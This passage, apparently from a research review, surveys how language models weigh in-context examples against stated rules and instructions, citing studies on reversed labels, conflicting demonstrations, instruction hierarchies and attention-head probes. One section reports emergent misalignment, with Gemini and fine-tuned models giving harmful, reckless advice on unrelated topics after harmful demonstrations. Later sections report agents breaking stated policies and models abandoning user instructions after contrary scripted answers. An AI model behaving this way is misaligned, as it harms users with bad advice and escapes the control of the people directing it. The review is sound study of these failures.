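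The models were also trained differently. The small networks of 2022 had learned to use context from sequences that could be solved by similarity alone. Gemini had learned from a vast amount of text, and Chan and colleagues had already found that larger language models relied more on rules in context. Learning in the weights differed too, since the small networks learned one classification task from scratch, while Gemini was trained on a small set of new facts in addition to what it had already learned.

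*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by teaching 18 open models artificial languages with precise grammars, using the same strings for both methods and no instructions. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning for telling grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones in the language taught. The two methods did equally well on other languages, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the original.

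Fine-tuning brought all the models to about the same level, but learning from context varied much more between them and improved with model size. Performance in context also changed when Ghosh and colleagues replaced a language's symbols but kept its grammar, even though the symbols did not affect which strings were correct.

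## Language models given examples alone

Examples without a stated rule can help a language model in two ways. They may show which familiar task the user wants, or they may contain a pattern that the model has to work out because it wasn't in the training data. Only the second case tests how a model extends examples. In the first, the model's behavior comes mostly from its weights, as in the networks of Gibson and colleagues that recognized a training chain and then used the probabilities stored for it.

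### Random and reversed labels

Early experiments suggested that language models mostly did the first. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six models 16 labelled examples of tasks such as detecting hate speech, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, even in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Examples with only wrong labels still worked better than no examples. The right kind of text and the right set of possible labels mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points.

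An inbox assistant of this kind would learn from the owner's examples that she sorts her mail into "archive" and "keep", but it would then sort the mail by its own idea of what belongs in an archive. Which emails she had archived or kept in the examples would hardly affect the sorting.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that models differed in whether they followed the labels in their examples. They reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", but scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that follows the examples should then score far below 50%. Small models barely changed their answers, but the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the most capable models of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

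The larger models also lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped models learn such meaningless labels but made them less likely to follow reversed ones. With all labels reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models against the original labels fell as low as 31%, whereas the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance.

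Later work confirms that labels matter but suggests that model size is less decisive. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversed labels usually made performance significantly worse. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes small models as unable to reverse their labels, and attributes this to the meanings of label words learned in training. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels in some tasks.

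Capable models can now learn an unfamiliar rule from examples alone, given enough of them. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested this with altered arithmetic, in which ordinary knowledge leads to wrong answers. Most models did better when given only the rule than when given only 512 examples, but GPT-5 scored slightly higher with the examples (87.7%) than with the rule (83.7%). The weaker models used the strange examples rather than treating them as noise, but failed to find the rule.

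### Two rules that fit the same examples

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave models eight examples that fitted two rules. In one task, the model had to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "have", to the front. In every example, the main auxiliary was also the first one. In the test sentences, another auxiliary came before the main one, as in "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". English grammar requires the question to begin with "Haven't", but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Have".

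Eight of the ten models did well on sentences like the examples. Their accuracy on the new kind of sentence varied widely, and size did not explain the differences. Models whose training included a lot of computer code did better. For example, CodeLlama beat a Llama 2 model twice its size at forming questions.

Examples that spelled out the grammar of each sentence before the answer tended to improve accuracy on familiar sentences but not on new ones. They could also lower accuracy. In a related test, models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Some pairs shared so many words that the second sentence seemed to follow when it did not. On these pairs, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 91% to 57% when its examples included written reasoning.

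The prompts of Mueller and colleagues are what Dasgupta and colleagues call a cue-conflict condition, which measures feature-level bias. Many models in 2023 were biased toward features of word order over features of grammar. A model that moved the wrong verb may have been following a rule about position, since "move the first auxiliary" is as much a rule as "move the main auxiliary", or it may have been comparing the new sentence with the examples. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, though they are sometimes taken as evidence that models lack rules.

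### Right answers without the right rule

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this question more directly by asking models both to state a rule and to use it. In each example, a hidden rule turned a short list of digits into another list, such as by replacing the first two numbers with the sum of the last two. After five examples with lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 gave the right output for a new list 79% of the time but stated the right rule only 44% of the time. GPT-4o's figures were 68% and 41%.

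The models also relied on examples close to the new problem. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o got 84% right when every number in each example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list, 66% with random examples, and 49% when every number was more than 1 away. Its correct answers also clustered among similar lists. In one setting, when it solved a list, it also solved over 90% of the closest lists. In another setting, it solved only about half of all possible lists.

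The gap between stating and using a rule is weak evidence for exemplar-based generalization, because a model may be able to apply a rule it cannot state. The drop in accuracy with distance from the examples is better evidence, since a learner that generalizes from exemplars should show it. But a learner with a slightly wrong rule might also do best near its examples, because rules that agree on one list often agree on similar lists.

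The models that Li, Cao and colleagues tested answered without much intermediate work. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, behave differently in at least one respect. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested such models on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids share a hidden transformation. A model's stated rule almost always matched the grid it produced, whether or not the grid was correct. We would expect this match if the model applied its stated rule, but it could also have produced the grid first and then described it.

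Scores on these puzzles have risen quickly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B solved 86.67% of an older set, compared with 25.56% for Qwen3-32B, an earlier and slightly larger model. Models did notably worse on a new set. High scores also do not show which method a model uses. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that were better at stating the rules also tended to play better, but the rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 in people. Some of the models' successes may have come from retrieving examples they had seen. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and Aioanei, 2026) found that small models' accuracy fell sharply when a puzzle kept its rule and only the grid size changed.

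### One wrong example among several

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested how a single wrong example affects a model that must infer a rule from examples alone. In one task, a question mark stood for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The model had to infer the operation from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and then solve a new problem. In the other task, pairs of invented words stood for a colour and an object. If the examples showed that "zandolex" meant purple, the model had to give that colour for an object it had not seen. The prompts explained the task but did not state the rule.

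The four models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Without examples, they did no better than chance. With four to eight correct examples, they mostly got more than 80% right, and Qwen3-4B got at least 99%.

Jiao and colleagues then changed the answer in one example so that it followed a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in the worst case. It fell even with seven correct examples and one wrong one. How much it fell depended on where the wrong example appeared in the prompt, although its position had no bearing on the right answer.

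Most of the new errors came from adopting the altered example's rule. When altering an example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed that example's operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. Only two wrong operators were possible, so a model choosing between them at random would have matched the altered example about half the time.

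The wrong example should have had little effect on a learner that weighed rules against all the evidence. Suppose the learner expects one example in ten to be wrong, with either of the other two operators equally likely. Each correct example then favours the right operator by 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1, and the wrong example cancels out one of the correct ones. With three correct examples and one wrong one, the odds are 324 to 1 in favour of the right operator. With seven correct and one wrong, they are about 34 million to 1.

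An exemplar-based learner that weighted every example equally would follow the wrong one a quarter of the time with four examples and an eighth of the time with eight. The average loss of 16 points is much closer to these rates. But the new problem had new numbers, so the models could not have copied an old answer and had to take an operator from the examples and apply it. They therefore seem to have applied a rule, but to have chosen it by weighing the examples, some more heavily than others.

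The experiment only partly tests the earlier prediction about counterexamples, because the researchers did not vary how closely the altered example resembled the new problem. It does show that one example can have far more influence than its share of the evidence warrants.

It also helps explain why random labels did so little damage in 2022. The models that Min and colleagues tested could often already do the tasks from their training, and needed the examples mainly to recognize which task they were being given. In the tasks of Jiao and colleagues, the models could get the rule only from the examples. The list puzzles in *MIRAGE* were similar, and one wrong example out of three cut GPT-4o's accuracy on new lists from 66% to 15%.

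In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of examples and gave each new input its correct answer. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. The rule was the same, so a model that had extracted it would not have been affected by the change.

### Where the wrong rule takes hold

Jiao and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a network's internal state, to detect whether each operator was present in the examples. With one altered example, the probes detected both the right operator and the wrong one, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The models had therefore not discarded the minority rule at the start.

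A second method, the logit lens, converts the model's state at each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. Neither operator had much probability until the late layers, where the two rose together. In the case shown in detail, the altered example lowered the correct operator's final probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the incorrect operator's from zero to 0.22.

They propose that the conflict arises in the earlier layers and that the later layers sometimes resolve it wrongly. To test this, they looked for the attention heads involved. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Those they call vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to certain positions in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the example there changes. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, shift their support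 from the right operator toward the wrong one when a single example changes.

Switching off five to ten heads of either kind usually made the models more accurate on prompts with a wrong example, while switching off random heads made them less accurate. The largest relative gains were 11.12% for vulnerability heads and 10.33% for susceptible heads, enough to raise a model from 50% accuracy to about 55%. Qwen3-4B never gained as much as 2%. The heads therefore contribute to the errors but account for only part of them.

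In Qwen3-4B, the word and arithmetic tasks shared 10 of their 20 most susceptible attention heads and 4 of their 20 most vulnerable ones. Switching off the susceptible heads found in the word task also improved performance on the arithmetic task, by 3.8% on average across models. Perhaps models use task-specific mechanisms to detect a conflict but more general ones to resolve it.

### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

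In all these experiments, the examples and the test came from the same task, but examples can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Researchers first saw this when a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Afonin et al. then produced it with narrow examples in a prompt. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to put the context first made the effect stronger.

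Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, object that "context" covers too many things. A prompt may contain harmful text as a demonstration of how to answer or as a document to consult. They tested both uses by giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice, about either money or extreme sports. The advice was presented as an assistant's answers to users' questions in one version, and word for word as extracts from other sources in the other.

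The model then answered 64 other questions, and a second model judged the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and coherent, to separate a change of goal from a loss of ability. Across ten sets of financial advice, the misalignment rate averaged 30.6% after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The rate was higher after demonstrations for every set, and human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found a similar gap.

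A further experiment used one set of financial advice and changed only its presentation.

| Presentation of the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

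The rate stayed at zero when the researchers replaced the harmful advice with safe advice on the same subjects, so evidently neither the question-and-answer format nor the request to continue was enough by itself. A nonzero rate required both harmful answers in the context and something that led the model to treat them as behaviour to continue.

Several models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no gap. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for financial advice. When Grok was prompted to continue in the same manner, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned if the bad financial advice came from its own earlier turns, but less than 2% were if it came from a software tool. Gemini showed no such difference.

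For financial advice, Gemini's gap was largest with two to eight demonstrations and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. If the effect depended on summed similarity, more examples should have widened the gap, although a longer prompt may have made the pattern easier for a safety-trained model to recognize.

### A character or an abstract resemblance

Resemblance in topic or wording cannot explain much of this. Liu and colleagues selected 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health, crime or people in crisis. The rate of misaligned answers to these questions was 28.6% after financial advice and 31.4% after sports advice, nearly as high as for the full set. The published averages imply a rate of about 33% for the other 29 questions in both cases. In one example, a question about isolation after moving abroad drew the advice to cut off existing social support and adapt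 by force. The documents contained the same harmful words as the demonstrations but had almost no effect.

A more natural explanation is that Gemini inferred something general about the assistant in the prompt, such as a reckless character or a policy of giving reckless answers, and answered accordingly. Emergent misalignment would then come from following an abstract rule that covers far more than the examples do.

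In the Bayesian account from the number game, such an inference depends on how the examples were chosen and on the model's prior. "Reckless about money" and "reckless about everything" are both consistent with eight financial examples. The size principle would strongly favour the narrower policy if the examples were random draws from the cases in which the assistant is reckless. But in a conversation the user chooses the topics, and if the model takes this into account, the fact that every question was about money favours neither policy. The model would then favour the broader policy if it had learned from its training text that people who are reckless about money are often reckless in general.

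The rival explanation is similarity on abstract features. Two questions that share no words or topic may both ask for advice, or both allow a similar kind of personal opinion in the answer. If the model represents them similarly, an exemplar-based learner would apply the behaviour it learned for one to the other. The best evidence that this can happen comes from fine-tuning, so it concerns information stored in the weights rather than given in context.

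Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in a model's internal state before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. The researchers grouped the prompts by distance and averaged the scores within each group, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is for individual prompts.

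The researchers also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the model had simply acquired a bad character, the format of its training data should have mattered less. When the researchers gave a model a harmful character directly through a prompt, distance did not affect its answers.

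The distance effect may also occur because some prompts leave more room for harm than others. A request to translate a sentence, for example, leaves little room for bad advice. In three of the four datasets, the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more misalignment on prompts that left more room for it. But openness cannot explain the whole effect, because Li, Dai and colleagues also found it with insecure code, where open-ended prompts were not clearly closer to the training data.

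Work by Askin and colleagues suggests which abstract features matter. They fine-tuned models on bad answers that combined one of three topics (medicine, finance or sports) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summarizing). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. In an artificial dataset where they controlled both kinds of similarity, misalignment increased with each, but task similarity had the larger effect.

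If the same holds for examples in a prompt, Gemini's results no longer favour the view that it inferred a character over the view that it generalised by similarity. All eight demonstrations gave advice, and a learner that attends mainly to the type of task would be as reckless when advising on loneliness as on money. The unrelated questions included philosophy, creative writing and requests for advice, and comparing the answers across these kinds of question would decide between the two views. An inferred character should affect all of them, though the effect may vary with how much room each leaves for harm.

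The effect was uneven across questions. The rate of misaligned answers was higher after financial demonstrations than after documents on only 21 of the 35 unrelated questions. This is consistent with similarity on abstract features, but also with a character that the model expresses only when a question gives it the opportunity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found comparable unevenness after fine-tuning. A model's internal state when it read a question, measured before fine-tuning, predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in how well aligned its answers were after fine-tuning.

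Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that all these rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces one apparent pattern in fine-tuned models to the length of the training responses. Liu and colleagues guarded against some of these problems by using new questions, several prompt formats and human raters, but they did not set out to distinguish between a character and an abstract resemblance as explanations.

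A single counterexample might show whether the model has inferred a reckless character or is going by resemblance to the examples. The demonstrations in the main experiment were all harmful. Suppose a researcher added one careful, sensible answer to a request for a poem. If the model has inferred a reckless character, the new answer is evidence against that inference, and misaligned answers should become rarer on every kind of question. If the model is going by resemblance, even an abstract one, misaligned answers should decrease most for requests to write something and least for requests for advice.

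## Language models given an instruction, with and without contrary examples

A model given an instruction but no examples has nothing in its context to imitate. It could still rely on similarity by writing whatever usually follows such instructions in its training data. A good test therefore needs instructions whose correct answers look very unlike ordinary text.

### Rules for invented languages

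In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) wrote such instructions by describing invented languages without giving samples. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction tuning, and a Qwen model with and without written reasoning, and collected 50 answers per task from each.

One task tested whether models were following the rule or just repeating the prompt. The prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. A control prompt contained the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English. A model that only repeats its prompt should use the rare pairs in both stories. The rare pairs made up a median of 57% of letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories in the new language, compared with 0.2% in its English stories. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed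 similarly large differences, but Llama used almost none of the pairs in either story.

Another rule was to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and give it the ending "-qw". When a second version specified that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, all the models chose less closely related verbs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary text tend to be related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying the endings would have changed the meaning. Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly. In another translation task, the correct answer contained symbols that appeared nowhere in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the key was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

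The successes show that a model can follow a stated rule even when a different answer would more closely resemble familiar text. They don't show how reliably models do this, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that it happens. The failures suggest that familiarity still matters. Most models scored lower on writing in rare letter pairs, which has one main requirement, than on the double verbs, which have two or three. This comparison is rough because each task had its own measure of success. Similarly, *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that, in everyday requests, models follow counterintuitive instructions, such as a strict ban on bullet points, much less well than conventional ones.

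### An instruction against 50 scripted answers

In Camassa and Shiller's trials, the user first gave the model an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". Between 1 and 50 turns followed, each with a factual question and a scripted answer that broke the instruction, such as "EU". The model then answered a new question itself. Camassa and Shiller used 12 conversation lengths and 35 sets of questions at each, for 420 trials per model and condition.

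In five conditions, both the instruction and the scripted answers used a fixed phrase. In eight others, both involved a real task. For example, the instruction asked the model to translate each question into Russian while the scripted answers were in French, or to write JavaScript while the scripted answers were in Python. On average, models followed the instruction 27% of the time with fixed phrases and 43% of the time with tasks. The table shows 8 of the 13 models.

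| Model | Fixed phrase: average | Turns until 50% or lower | Task: average | Turns until 50% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | Never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes 4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
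| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

These averages depend on the choice of conversation lengths. Six of the 12 lengths had eight scripted turns or fewer, so an average over only the long conversations would be lower for most models.

With fixed phrases, general ability doesn't explain the differences between models, which were not significantly related to scores on a test of scientific knowledge or a test of instruction-following. Training seems to matter more. Camassa and Shiller compared three training stages of one model, OLMo. It followed the instruction 4% of the time after training on sample responses and 22% after further training on which of two responses people prefer. A final stage of reinforcement learning made no difference.

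These figures may not apply to newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.5. Two Llama models of the same size differed by 13 points on the tasks, so a model's rate is not a safe guide to its successor's.

### Trained values as a third source

The content of the instruction also mattered. Models followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time when the scripted answers said "I hate being helpful", but 18% of the time when the two phrases were swapped. They also followed an instruction to say that the earth is round (33%) more often than one to say that it is flat (23%).

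Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, following the friendly or true instructions 87% of the time and the others 6% of the time. If its remaining answers repeated the scripted phrase, as the scoring assumes, it gave the friendly or true phrase in about nine trials out of ten, whether the instruction or the examples called for it. Its average of 49% is therefore weak evidence of whether it generally favours instructions or examples. Its training seems to have decided the answer in most of these trials.

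The pattern was less consistent in a task where models had to express a liking or dislike for being helpful in their answers. GPT-5.2 followed the friendly instruction 48 points more often than the unfriendly one, but Kimi K2 followed the unfriendly one 51 points more often.

### Varied answers and written reasoning

Tasks, unlike fixed phrases, require the model to read the question and give varied answers. To find out which of these differences made models more robust, Camassa and Shiller added two kinds of trial. In one, the instruction was to classify each question as science or humanities, but all the scripted answers said "economics". This task requires reading the question but allows only one-word answers. In the other, the instruction asked for random facts about animals and the scripted answers gave facts about geography, or the reverse. These answers varied but had nothing to do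 with the questions.

| Model | "USA" against "EU" | Classifying questions | Animal facts | Geography facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 20% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 17% | 94% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 93% | 73% | 51% |

They conclude that varied answers help models keep following the instruction, and that answers engaging with the question do not. The results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 fit this, but Llama 3.3 followed the instruction much less often when the answers varied, so the conclusion rests on two models. Those two may behave this way because a model can repeat a fixed phrase by copying it, but must have picked up the topic to produce a new fact about geography.

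Written reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested it on. Hermes 4 rose from 2% to 68% with fixed phrases. In the tasks, Hermes 4 rose from 4% to 60% and GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92%.

The published figures for GPT-5.2 with fixed phrases are inconsistent. Without reasoning, its rate is 10% in the main results but 17% in the comparison with the reasoning version. The main results cover the five fixed-phrase conditions, and the comparison is also described as an average over all of them, so the difference is unexplained. The reasoning version's rate is 64% in that comparison but 53% in a separate check on the effect of random sampling. The gain from reasoning is large whichever figures are used, since the smallest possible increase is from 17% to 53%.

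In some trials, Hermes followed the examples even though its written reasoning showed that it had noticed their conflict with the instruction. In one, it decided that the user had probably meant French and had written "Russian" by mistake. In another, it concluded that it must have been programmed to avoid saying "I hate being helpful". In a third, it noted that the earlier answers were wrong and that it should say "USA", but then answered "EU".

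### Predictions and a hint

Camassa and Shiller also asked the models, just before the final question, to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, only about 10 points more often than if the models had always predicted the pattern, which they followed in about 73% of these trials. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction in 93% of trials but predicted that it would in only 14%.

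Asking models to predict their own behaviour also changed how some of them behaved. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 33% of the time after making a prediction, compared with 10% otherwise, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 41% without a prediction to 14% with one.

In a further control, the instruction warned the model that the user would script some of its answers and stop at some point, after which the model should take care to give the instructed answer. Gemma 3 12B rose from 14% to 54%, Gemma 3 27B rose from 8% to 35%, and three other models improved by 4 to 17 points. But Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, so the average gain over the six models was only 8 points and not statistically significant.

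Camassa and Shiller suggest that Llama's 48-point drop was noise from a small sample, but the drop seems too large for that, given 15 trials at each of several lengths. The warning might have confused the model because it includes the rival phrase or because it leaves the model to judge when the scripting has ended.

The gains are easier to interpret, because the warning removes a reason to follow the pattern. Without the warning, a model could reasonably take the scripted answers as evidence of what the user wants, since the user has carried on for up to 50 turns without complaining. A human translator might also wonder whether French is fine if someone asked for Russian and then accepted 43 answers in French. Some of the failures to follow instructions in the main results may therefore be sensible inferences about the user, though this can hardly explain why four models stopped following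 the instruction after a single contrary answer.

### One sentence can be enough

A contrary example can also change how a model interprets an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky told a model to read one word as another, using word pairs built from 30 words. After the instruction, they added a sentence that used one of the two words, either in its ordinary sense or in place of the other. The effect depended on how that sentence related to the instruction.

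| Instruction | Sentence that follows | Relation | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reinforcing | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Competing | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Contradicting | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Compatible | Weakened |

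Each sentence reversed one instruction but not the other, so neither a fixed rule nor simple imitation of the latest sentence explains the model's answers. Repeating a recent word also poorly explains the compatible case, because the sentence contained "mouse" yet made that word less likely. But this decrease was small and sometimes absent when Goworek and Dubossarsky worded the instruction differently.

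The reversals are not clearly disobedience, because the instruction told the model how to read a word, while the test measured which word it would write. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse" when describing the animal. Seeing a sentence that uses "mouse" normally could make this more likely without contradicting the instruction.

### Contrary answers or a distant instruction

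In Camassa and Shiller's trials, every extra scripted answer also moved the instruction one turn further back, and distance alone may weaken an instruction. *SEQUOR* (2026), which tested models in conversations of up to 50 turns, found that they followed even a single constraint from the first turn less and less well as the conversation went on. In the simpler versions of the test, accuracy fell by up to 12%. Distance may not be the only cause of this decline, because a model's first mistake can become a contrary example for its later answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that errors in an assistant's earlier turns make its next answer worse, even if the model would not normally make those errors.

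Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They used 28 instructions that a program could check answers against, such as starting every response with "Indeed" or never using the word "hate". In some conversations all the earlier answers obeyed the instruction, in others they all broke it, and in a third group the researchers left them unaltered. The instruction appeared either once at the start or in every user turn. The results below are for Llama 3 70B.

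| Earlier answers | Instruction appears | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey it | Once | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| Obey it | Every turn | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| Unaltered | Once | 63% | 53% | 49% |
| Unaltered | Every turn | 75% | 64% | 61% |
| Break it | Once | 59% | 31% | 16% |
| Break it | Every turn | 76% | 53% | 31% |

After answers that broke the instruction, compliance fell from 76% to 31% even though the instruction was right next to the final question, so distance cannot explain the fall. When the instruction was given only once and the earlier answers obeyed it, compliance barely changed. For this model, the contrary answers evidently caused most of the loss of compliance.

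For Gemma 2 27B, however, compliance with an instruction given once fell from 77% to 64% between 10 and 50 turns when the earlier answers obeyed it, and by about as much, from 55% to 43%, when they broke it. Longer conversations seem to have reduced Gemma's compliance in both cases. In another test, where the conversation contained a single contrary answer five turns before the end, Gemma complied 34% of the time at 25 turns. Repeating the instruction whenever the model broke it raised this to 78%, whereas replacing each offending answer with a compliant one raised it to only 41%.

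All three kinds of conversation do more than add distance from the instruction. Answers that obey the instruction also demonstrate it. Even without the instruction, Llama 3 70B complied in 59% of cases after 50 turns of obedient answers and in 35% after unaltered ones. Unaltered answers happen to follow some instructions and break others, since an ordinary answer usually avoids the word "hate" but rarely starts with "Indeed". If the instruction is repeated and the assistant ignores it 49 times in a row, the conversation also demonstrates ignoring it.

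The effect of an instruction's position can depend on message boundaries, not only on distance. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions and changed only how they were delivered. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the cases where they followed either one. When the same instructions were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%. A study of contrary examples therefore has to keep message boundaries fixed as well as length.

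### Contrary examples and rival instructions

Developers often try to resolve conflicts within a prompt with an instruction hierarchy, which usually ranks sources from highest to lowest priority as system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. A model that kept to this order would have followed the instruction in all of Camassa and Shiller's trials, because a user's instruction outranks the assistant's earlier answers.

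*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, and all of them did much worse when instructions from different sources conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92% on the underlying tasks but only 14% when a lower-ranked source contained a conflicting instruction. The same model resisted contrary examples better than almost any other in the fixed-phrase trials. Following an instruction despite contrary examples therefore seems to be a different ability from ranking two instructions, and training for one may not improve the other.

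The effects of the two kinds of conflict can also add up. In *IHDec* (2026), models broke the system instruction most often when the user had contradicted it twice over several turns. The study links this partly to the conversation history, which by then contained answers in the format the user had asked for.

### A repeated pattern can be a rule

When the model followed the examples instead of the instruction in the translation trials, it had to take something general from the examples ("translate the question into French") and apply it to a new question. Repeating an earlier answer would not have produced a correct French translation. A learner does the same when it infers a rule from demonstrations and prefers it to the stated one, so it would be misleading to say that the model copied a pattern instead of following a rule.

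An exemplar-based learner would also answer in French, because every earlier answer was in French, so the translation trials have the same limitation as those with fixed phrases. Trials in which the model follows the instruction instead of the examples are no clearer, because a model that translates into Russian may be applying the instruction as a rule or doing what its training data shows for similar requests.

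The speed at which models stop following the instruction does not clearly show whether they generalize by rule or by similarity. If each contrary answer adds a fixed amount of similarity, the exemplar calculation predicts a gradual decline. A learner that weighs the stated rule against an inferred one should switch more suddenly, because each new answer multiplies the odds. Llama 3.1 kept to its fixed phrase almost perfectly for about 30 turns, then fell to 49% by turn 50. This looks like a sudden switch, but a gradual shift could also produce it, because the main trials always took the model's most probable answer and so showed no change until the rival answer became more probable.

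*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) is more informative about similarity because the earlier decisions did not contradict the instruction. The agents, which ran on small models on the user's own device, had already applied a stated policy correctly. They then broke it on a new case that looked like an earlier one but required a different decision. People made the same kind of mistake with Builders and Diggers. The agents had no contrary instruction or incorrect example to follow, so resemblance is the most natural explanation. However, they might have inferred too broad a rule from the precedents, such as "approve requests of this kind". A test could rule this out only by varying how closely the new case resembles the old ones while the inferred rule still applies.

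### Separating source, mode and distance

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the inbox assistant three possible actions: one that follows the instruction, one that follows a rule inferred from the examples, and one that copies the most similar example.

Suppose the instruction is "Forward invoices above £1,000 to the accountant and archive the rest". In the examples, the assistant has archived small invoices from W and X, as instructed, but has left W's large invoices in the inbox. A large invoice then arrives from X. If the assistant forwards the invoice, it has followed the instruction. If it leaves the invoice in the inbox, it may have inferred that large invoices stay there. If it archives the invoice, it has probably relied on the similarity to X's small ones.

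If the assistant leaves the invoice in the inbox, it could still be following either a rule about size or similarity to the examples, because the new invoice also resembles W's large ones in size. The experimenter should therefore vary the irrelevant details. Suppose the assistant ignores the instruction and goes by similarity, there is one example of each kind, and a mismatch in size or supplier each multiplies similarity by 0.2. The assistant then has a 45% probability of leaving the invoice in the inbox. If the invoice also shares three details with X's old one that W's lack, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5, that probability falls to 11%, and the assistant archives the invoice in nearly all other cases. An assistant that had inferred a rule about size would leave it in the inbox just as often with the added details as without them.

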